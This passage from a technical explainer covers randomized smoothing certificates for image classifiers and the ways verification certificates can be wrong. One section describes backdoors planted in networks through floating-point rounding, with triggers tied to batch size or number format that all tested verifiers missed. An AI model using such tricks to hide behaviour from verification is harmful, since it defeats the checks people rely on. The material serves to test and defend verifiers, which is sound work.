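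PT-LiRPA's "safe" answers therefore hold with a stated confidence, which was at least 99% in the published tests on competition problems. The remaining 1% is the allowed chance that the random draws led the verifier to a wrong answer about the noise set, not the probability that the camera fails. The planted counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues would be a demanding test, because a counterexample can occupy so little of the noise set that no draw comes near it.

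## Certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier around a base network and certifies the new classifier rather than the base network. The smoothed classifier runs the base network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the class it predicts most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves how far the input can move before this majority prediction might change. The proof uses only the base network's predictions, so it applies to networks of any size or design.

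### From random draws to a radius

The added noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ in every pixel value and no correlation between pixels. Cohen and colleagues' procedure first runs the base network on 100 noisy copies and takes the most frequent class as its candidate. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies and counts how often the network returns the candidate. From this count, a standard formula gives a lower bound p on the true probability of that class, with 99.9% confidence. If p is at most 1/2, the procedure abstains. Otherwise, the smoothed classifier returns the same class after every change to the image with a Euclidean length below

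R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian function Φ.

For example, suppose σ = 0.25 and the network returns the candidate on 99,100 of the 100,000 copies. The lower bound is then p = 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, R is about 0.58.

In the two-pixel network, noise with σ = 0.25 causes an error 2.46% of the time, as calculated in the previous section. The exact p is therefore 0.9754, which gives R = 0.49, compared with the base network's threshold of 0.5 for a ball.

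### Why the theorem holds

If the image moves by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The proof considers every base network that returns the right class with probability p before the move, and looks for the one that loses the most. That network makes its errors where the move increases the density of copies by the largest factor. For Gaussian noise, this factor depends only on a copy's position along the direction of δ, and it grows in that direction. The worst network is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. After the move, it returns the right class with probability

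Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is below R. In the example with R = 0.58, a change of length 0.3 can lower the probability from 99% to 87% at worst, so the majority stays the same.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from p alone, because the linear classifier is one of the networks consistent with p. A real base network is rarely that unfavourable, so the smoothed classifier may be robust to perturbations larger than R.

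### Added noise, sensor noise and the certified change

The smoothed classifier adds noise with standard deviation σ to the image it receives, which already contains sensor noise. In the theorem, sensor noise is therefore part of the change δ, and the certificate covers it only if the length of δ is below R.

The difference matters because σ = 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels out of 255, while the resulting certificate covers much weaker sensor noise. If the base network gives the right answer on 99% of copies with noise at this σ, the certified radius is 0.58. For an input the size of VGG-16's, a ball of that radius contains independent Gaussian noise 99% of the time only if the sensor's standard deviation is at most 0.38 levels. For a 32 × 32 colour photograph, the limit is 2.6 levels. The limits are this low because the proof, as with any safe ball, must also cover the worst direction.

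Stronger sensor noise may still be harmless. Adding 12 levels of independent sensor noise to 64 levels of deliberate noise gives only 65 in total, so the vote would probably change little. A guarantee for that case requires replacing R with a sampling bound on the failure probability.

A deployed camera supplies only the noisy image. Certifying that image is still useful because, if the clean image lies within the certified radius R of it, the smoothed classifier assigns both images the same class.

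The radius is a poor guide to the base network's own flip threshold. Suppose a network misclassifies altered copies of an image exactly when the first pixel has brightened by 0.10 to 0.11. A change of 0.10 flips its prediction, but with σ = 0.25 only 1.5% of the noisy copies fall in that range, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of about 0.54. A base network can also be robust and receive no certificate. On a 32 × 32 colour photograph, noise with σ = 0.25 typically has a length of 14. If the base network is right on every image within a distance of 5 but guesses beyond that, it guesses on almost every noisy copy, and the procedure finds no certificate.

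The deployed classifier must also estimate the majority class from random draws, and it abstains when the vote is too close. Near the edge of the certified ball, the correct class may have barely more than half the votes. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this to force frequent abstentions without changing the true majority.

### Uneven noise gives ellipsoids

The certified set takes its shape from the added noise. If that noise has covariance matrix Σ, the certified changes are those with

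√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) < Φ⁻¹(p)

which is an ellipsoid. In the two-pixel network, noise of 0.2 in the first pixel and 0.4 in the second gives p = 0.970. The certified ellipse extends to 0.38 along the first pixel and 0.75 along the second, whereas the disc above extends to 0.49 in both directions. The ellipse suits a sensor whose second pixel is noisier.

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) sets a separate noise level for every pixel of each image. It maximises the volume of the certified ellipsoid while trying to keep the largest certified ball inside it. On ImageNet, the share of test images with a correct prediction and a certified radius of at least 1.0 was 41% with one fixed σ, 46% with a single σ tuned for each image, and 62% with *ANCER*. The time per image rose from 110 to 147 seconds.

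But the theorem assumes that the noise stays the same when the image changes, and a slightly changed image would get its own noise levels. Eiras and colleagues therefore store every certified region and check new inputs against them. When two regions overlap, they count an abstention in their reported results. Each prediction takes more computation as more regions are stored, and the results can depend on the order of the inputs. They recommend the method for offline use, which rules out using it in most cameras.

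A fixed Σ from the sensor's calibration would need no memory, and its ellipsoid would have the same shape as the sensor noise. But to contain 99% of that noise on 3,072 values, the ellipsoid would need a radius of 57 standard deviations of the sensor noise. With p = 0.99, the certified radius is only 2.33 standard deviations of the added noise. The added noise would therefore have to be about 25 times as strong as the sensor's, or about 80 brightness levels for the cleanest phone pictures in SIDD.

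### Noise on blur and brightness settings

A classifier can also randomise a few parameters instead of every pixel. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) runs the base network on copies with random amounts of blur, brightness, contrast or shift. The theorem carries over when applying the effect twice is the same as applying it once with a different setting. For brightness, adding b and then a random amount β is the same as adding b + β. An unknown change in brightness therefore only moves the distribution of β, and the earlier proof applies in one dimension. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, the certificate covers every brightness change up to 0.47. On a VGG-16 input, a change of 0.47 has a Euclidean length of about 180, far larger than any radius that pixel noise could certify.

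This composition rule fails when the camera clips. Once brightening has turned part of a picture white, a random darkening can't restore the lost detail.

For Gaussian blur, the squared widths add up. A blur of 3 pixels followed by one of 4 pixels equals a blur of 5. Blur can't be negative, so Li, Rimanic and colleagues draw the squared width from an exponential distribution. With mean m, the certificate covers additional squared widths up to

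−m·ln(2(1 − p))

For p = 0.99 this is 3.9m, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would give 2.33m. With m = 1, the smoothed classifier tolerates any blur up to about 2 pixels wide. The comparison with Gaussian noise assumes that the base network reaches the same p under both distributions, which may not be true of a real network.

The blur certificate covers only images made by applying Gaussian blur to the clean image, without readout noise. Li, Rimanic and colleagues combine blur, brightness, contrast and shift in one certificate, but it does not cover independent pixel noise either.

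### Rotation and camera motion

Rotations of digital images do not compose exactly. Turning an image twice by 15° gives a slightly different result from turning it once by 30°, because the software interpolates between pixels each time. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) therefore bounds the interpolation error. Depending on how this bound is obtained, the guarantee may be heuristic, hold over a distribution of images, or hold for an individual image.

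*TSS* avoids composing rotations by going back to pixel noise:

1. Rotate the image to a series of angles across the range.
2. Compute an ordinary smoothing radius for each rotated image.
3. Bound the distance in pixel space from every intermediate rotation to the nearest image in the series.

If that distance is always smaller than the radii, the prediction holds for the whole range. The first two steps multiply the number of samples needed, since every angle needs its own certificate. The third needs many extra rotations and a limit on how fast the pixels can change between them. With this method, Li, Rimanic and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images for rotations of up to 30° in either direction. The certified effect includes bilinear interpolation, so the result applies to software rotation but not necessarily to a tilted camera. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more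 complex transformations and performs about as well as *TSS* on Gaussian blur and translation.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) lists, among earlier work on camera robustness, two papers by Hu and colleagues that apply smoothing to real changes of viewpoint. Camera-motion smoothing adds the noise to the camera's position or angle. Each noisy copy is a new view that must be projected from a 3D model of the scene, so 100,000 draws would require 100,000 projected views. The later pixel-wise version adds noise to the pixels instead, so it needs projected views only at selected camera positions. These views must be close enough together for the pixel radii to cover the gaps, as with rotation. The deterministic enclosures of Durand and colleagues need neither random draws nor a 3D model, but they assume a flat scene.

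*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator to vary the image, adding Gaussian noise to the latent vector from which the generator produces it. As with the learned generators described earlier, the certified radius has no physical unit and covers only images that the generator can produce.

### Hybrid smoothing

Some classifiers take discrete inputs, such as words, as well as an image. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) randomly replaces text tokens and adds Gaussian noise to the image at the same time. Separate certificates for the text and the image can't just be combined, because small changes to both may flip a prediction that neither change would flip alone. The paper's theorem instead finds the worst base classifier for both changes at once. For each possible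 change to the text, this reduces to solving an equation with one unknown.

They tested the method on a filter for unsafe combinations of text and image. The average certified image radius was 3.76 if an attacker could also append one token, compared with 3.99 if the text stayed fixed. These radii look large beside those for ordinary classifiers mainly because the filter does not use a majority vote. It flags an input if the probability of "unsafe" exceeds 0.0046%, which changes the radius to

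σ·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.000046))

With σ = 1, even p = 0.5 gives a radius of 3.9. The certificate covers only "unsafe" verdicts, and such a low threshold could cause many false alarms on harmless inputs.

A full hybrid certificate took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. A faster variant took 44 seconds but lowered the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55. For camera noise, the method would suit a network that receives an image and discrete sensor settings. It does not directly cover faulty pixels at unknown positions, because the theorem requires specifying in advance which inputs are discrete.

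### Accuracy and sampling cost

A larger σ allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with the best σ for each radius.

| Radius | σ | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

They trained the base networks on images with the same noise. The theorem doesn't require this, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that a useful radius usually does. Accuracy can fall severely as the noise increases. On radar images of vehicles, *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.45% accuracy at σ = 0.002, 28.91% at 0.01 and 20.00% at 0.02.

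One remedy is to remove the added noise before classification. The theorem allows any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. The denoiser's mistakes lower p but don't invalidate R. Delattre and colleagues use this approach for the images in their filter. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces noise more simply, by replacing the pixels in each group with their average. Averaging also removes detail within each group, so the method tries to group pixels of similar brightness and colour.

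Brignac and colleagues replace the noise with synthetic radar views from other angles. A vote over ten views was right on 94.72% of the unattacked images and on at least 85% under each attack in their comparison. However, the Gaussian theorem does not apply to these views, so the results are test evidence rather than certificates.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier labels all 100,000 copies correctly, the lower bound on p is about 0.99993, so R can't exceed 3.8σ. For σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, and ten times as many copies would raise it only to 1.09. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 images at more than 1,500 hours of GPU time.

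Predicting a class without certifying a radius requires fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on only 1%. Newer hardware is faster, but a camera that takes 30 pictures per second leaves only 0.033 seconds for each. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes that need less computation but whose guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over images and not for each one.

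### Why the boxes are so small

For an image with d values, the largest box inside a ball of radius R has half-width R/√d. For R = 0.58, that is 5.3 brightness levels on an MNIST digit, 2.7 on a 32 × 32 colour photograph and 0.38 on a VGG-16 input. Gaussian smoothing can't certify a larger box from p alone, since the corners would lie outside the ball. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues proved that the certifiable ℓ∞ radius also shrinks with dimension for a broad class of other noise distributions.

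Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. If an image's width and height both grow by a factor of four, averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels divides the standard deviation of independent noise by four. A classifier could therefore use four times the σ and obtain four times the radius at the same p. The corners of a box with a given half-width are also four times as far from its center, so the certified half-width stays the same instead of shrinking. This works only if the extra pixels show the same objects in more detail. If recognition depends on fine details that appear only at the higher resolution, the larger σ will hide them.

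## When a certificate can be wrong

A certificate is a proof about a mathematical function and a set of images. It applies to a working camera only if the verifier's proof is correct, the camera's computer computes that exact function, and the sensor's images lie in that set. Any of these conditions can fail without any sign in the verifier's output.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most proofs treat weights, pixels and scores as real numbers, but computers run networks in floating point, which stores each number with a limited number of binary digits and rounds after every operation. Single precision, a common format, can store every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but it rounds 2^24 + 1 back to 2^24.

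Suppose someone writes the constant 1 in the two-pixel network's margin as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24:

m = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 − h1 − h2

In real arithmetic this changes nothing, and the prediction is still safe on every box with ε below 1/2. But a computer that adds the terms from left to right in single precision loses the 1. The computed margin is then 0 on the clean image and never positive on any other. If the computer cancels the two large numbers first, or uses double precision, the computed margin on the clean image is 1 again.

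Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can also make certificates wrong for networks that nobody has tampered with. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They darkened each certified image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then found the image with the smallest margin in the box around it. They changed that image's pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 and kept the changes that lowered the margin. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing a convolution, and in 82 of the 320 combinations they found a misclassified image inside a box that the verifier had certified as safe. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these cases.

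Sensor noise is unlikely to do the same, because the attack needs a clean image chosen to leave almost no margin. The largest margin it overcame was 0.00032. Jia and Rinard still warn against relying on a minimum margin as a safeguard, since a network's designer can scale the scores at will. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, certified none of the darkened digits, so it issued no false certificates for them. But it did certify a network that Jia and Rinard had built to exploit its rounding errors.

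In 2021, Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network by exploiting rounding inside the verifier's solver. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, inserted backdoors the same way, but with triggers that depend on the computer that runs the network. Their triggers are sums like the one above, which give different results in different number formats or orders of addition. The order depends on the processor, the software library and the batch size. On one graphics processor, a backdoored digit classifier classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

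All ten verifier configurations tested, including three of β-CROWN, missed the backdoor triggered by number format and the hardest of the three triggered by order. That last backdoor never became active in the eight computing environments tested, so it shows a gap in the proofs rather than an observed failure. Because an attacker has to plant such backdoors, they mainly concern people who buy networks from suppliers they don't trust.

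### Outward rounding and its cost

A verifier can account for rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up to the next number it can store. In single precision, it then encloses 2^24 + 1 between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2. Subtracting 2^24 leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the true value, 1, and the computed value, 0.

Outward rounding protects the deployed network only if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the network does. If the verifier cancels the large numbers first, every step is exact, and the interval contains only the value 1. The verifier would then certify the two-pixel network above, although a computer that adds from left to right gets a margin of 0. Szász and colleagues prove that bound propagation with outward rounding has this weakness whenever the order is unknown or can vary. They suspect that finding the worst order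 is NP-hard.

A looser bound avoids the search for the worst order. If a neuron adds n products of weights and inputs, rounding changes the result by at most about

n · u · Σ|w_i·x_i|

in any order, where u is 2^−24 in single precision. For a neuron connected to all 784 pixels of a digit, this is about 0.00005 times the sum of the absolute products. A verifier could widen each neuron's range by this amount. In the two-pixel example, the large constants make the allowance greater than 1, so the verifier would rightly refuse a certificate. The formula doesn't cover Winograd convolution, which computes different products.

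The extra width grows as it passes through the later layers, as any interval width does. It also makes the verifier incomplete near the flip threshold. If the total allowance on the two-pixel network's margin is e, the verifier can certify boxes only up to ε = (1 − e)/2.

Controlling the rounding of every operation also slows the verifier. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating point on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics processors. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT competed in 2025 on a machine without a graphics processor. In 2026, it competed on a machine with one.

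Networks that compute with whole numbers avoid the problem, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as no sum exceeds the storage limit. A verifier can reason about exactly the values the camera's computer produces. However, the developer has to train and certify the network in whole-number form, since converting it after verification creates a different network.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

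Verifiers, like other programs, also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues attribute at least one error in the main track of the 2026 competition to each entrant in the table, and none to the other five.

| Verifier | Accepted answers | Errors | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 17 problem sets, 661 of them in sentence classification |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | sentence classification (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
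| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | sentence classification (54), three other sets (4) |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 3-SAT formulas |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | learned shear (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 3-SAT formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The error counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. A false proof may lead to an unsafe network being used in a camera, while an invalid counterexample only causes a false alarm. Agate's author, David Shriver, attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The results on the sentence-classification problems support this explanation: α,β-CROWN found 662 counterexamples and Agate made 661 errors, so most of Agate's verdicts there were probably right. NeuralSAT's 86 errors on the same problems may have a similar explanation,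 but the published counts are not enough to tell.

The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting an input slightly outside the noise set, but this changed the problem. Suppose the tolerance is 0.0001 and the noise set of the two-pixel network is the box with ε = 0.49995. A proof of safety is correct, yet the image (0.50005, 0) lies within the tolerance and has a margin of −0.0001, so both answers would have counted as right. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the tolerance described earlier applies only to the network's output. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that another implementation of the network may still give a different result in borderline cases.

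### Tests with known answers

SoundnessBench, the collection of networks with planted counterexamples, can expose a false proof even when no competing tool finds a counterexample, because its designers know where the networks fail. The 2026 version had two networks and 60 problems. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the set, answered all 60, with 14 proofs, 45 counterexamples and one error. PyRAT found only 7 counterexamples, and SuperSimple, which relies on a standard attack, found none. The planted images were therefore hard to find, and the verifiers that missed them mostly gave no verdict rather than a false proof.

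Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, took the opposite approach and built problems where the network is certainly robust. One of their nine designs starts with a layer that computes

t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β)

for each pixel x. This equals t whenever x lies between α and β. If the noise keeps x in that range, the rest of the network always receives the same input, so its output cannot change, however large and complicated it is. Another design uses pairs of neurons that receive the same sum s but add different constants, b > c. The difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative, but a verifier that relaxes the two neurons separately can get a negative lower bound.

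Troxell and colleagues gave five verifiers 225 such problems, with ten minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN solved 193 correctly and NeuralSAT 188. Several verifiers reported that robust networks were not robust, often because of numerical tolerances. This happened, for example, when the box's half-width was 99.9% of the threshold at which the prediction first flips. The researchers had computed that threshold with mixed-integer programming, so these labels depend on another solver's accuracy. The labels for the two designs above follow from algebra alone.

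False proofs appeared only in a separate test, which used boxes slightly larger than the threshold. One popular verifier, which Troxell and colleagues do not name in their main account, reported some of these boxes as safe. It had a bug in how it handled properties with several alternatives, such as "class 2 wins or class 3 wins", which is how the competition's format expresses a changed prediction. The developers have since fixed the bug.

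A simpler test works on any network. ACT runs the network on images sampled from the noise set and checks that every neuron's value lies within the range the verifier computed. If any value falls outside its range by more than rounding can explain, the verifier has a bug. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the verifier is correct, because the values from a few thousand samples may never reach the ends of the ranges.

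### Proofs that another program can check

Testing a verifier can't rule out a bug in its next run, but the verifier can write down its proof for a much smaller program to check. For branch and bound, the proof is a list of cases and, for each case, multipliers that combine its constraints into a contradiction.

The proof for the two-pixel network at ε = 0.4 has the three cases given earlier. When both neurons are on, a counterexample would have to satisfy 1 − 2·x1 ≤ 0, and the box requires x1 ≤ 0.4. Multiplying the second inequality by 2 and adding it to the first gives 1 ≤ 0.8, which is false. When only h1 is on, a counterexample would have to satisfy 1 − x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Adding x1 ≤ 0.4 and x2 ≤ 0.4 again gives 1 ≤ 0.8. When h1 is off, the upper line of the triangle limits h2 to 0.8, which leads to the same contradiction. The checker must confirm that the three cases cover the whole box, that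 the triangle is valid, and that the sums are correct. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers.

Every floating-point weight is an exact fraction, so a proof checker can calculate without rounding. This catches both bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but it takes more time, and a hard problem may have very many cases to store and check. The competition's organisers name mandatory proofs of safety as a long-term goal. Even a checked proof applies only to the network as computed in real arithmetic, unless the property allows for rounding in the deployed network.

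### When the noise model doesn't match the camera

A proof checker, like a verifier, takes the noise set as given, so only measurements on the camera can show whether the set is correct.

The noise parameters may have been measured under conditions that differ from those in use. Suppose a box covers 99% of the noise on a 32 × 32 colour photograph, which requires a half-width of 4.65σ. If the sensor warms up and σ doubles, about 62 of the 3,072 values will fall outside their intervals in a typical picture. To check the calibration, an engineer can photograph a static grey card repeatedly at several brightness levels, temperatures and ISO settings, and compare the measured variances with the line a·x + b. Many sensors also have pixels shielded from light, which allow a check during operation. The difference between two frames at 10,000 such pixels gives the variance of the readout noise with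 a standard error of about 1.4%, which is small enough to detect a 10% change. Checking a requires a scene of known brightness, because the shielded pixels receive no light.

An encoding for haze, blur or gain may omit the independent noise in each pixel. The test is to photograph a fixed scene while varying only the modelled effect, find the encoding parameters that best fit each picture, and subtract the image they produce from the picture. Whatever remains is missing from the noise set. The extra half-width needed at each pixel is at least the largest remainder measured there. Stripes in the remainder suggest row noise. For a learned encoding such as the *veriFIRE* surrogate, the remainder also includes the surrogate's error.

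The verified network may leave out some of the image processing. Many networks expect normalised pixels, for example with the average subtracted and the result divided by 0.25. If the verified network starts after that step, a certificate for 2/255 at its input covers a change of only 0.5/255 in the picture. Engineers can find such errors by recording the raw sensor values and the numbers that enter the deployed network, then checking whether the assumed processing turns one into the other. Changing one raw value by a known amount shows how far demosaicing or sharpening spreads it. This test needs several scenes because automatic exposure and noise reduction adapt to the picture. Running the same inputs through the camera's computer and the verifier's copy of the network, with different batch sizes, would also reveal some differences in arithmetic.

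Finally, certificates for test images don't cover new scenes. The standard CIFAR-10 network from the earlier experiments is certified at 2/255 on 66.04% of 10,000 test images. With 99% confidence, the certified share of new photographs from the same source is within about 1.2 percentage points of that figure. This margin doesn't apply to photographs taken at night or in another country. A labelled sample from the camera's surroundings would show whether the share still holds there.

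A camera can also run a fast verifier on each new picture. If the share of pictures that receive a certificate drops, the scenes or the noise may have changed. But the camera has no correct labels for these pictures, so some certified predictions may be wrong.
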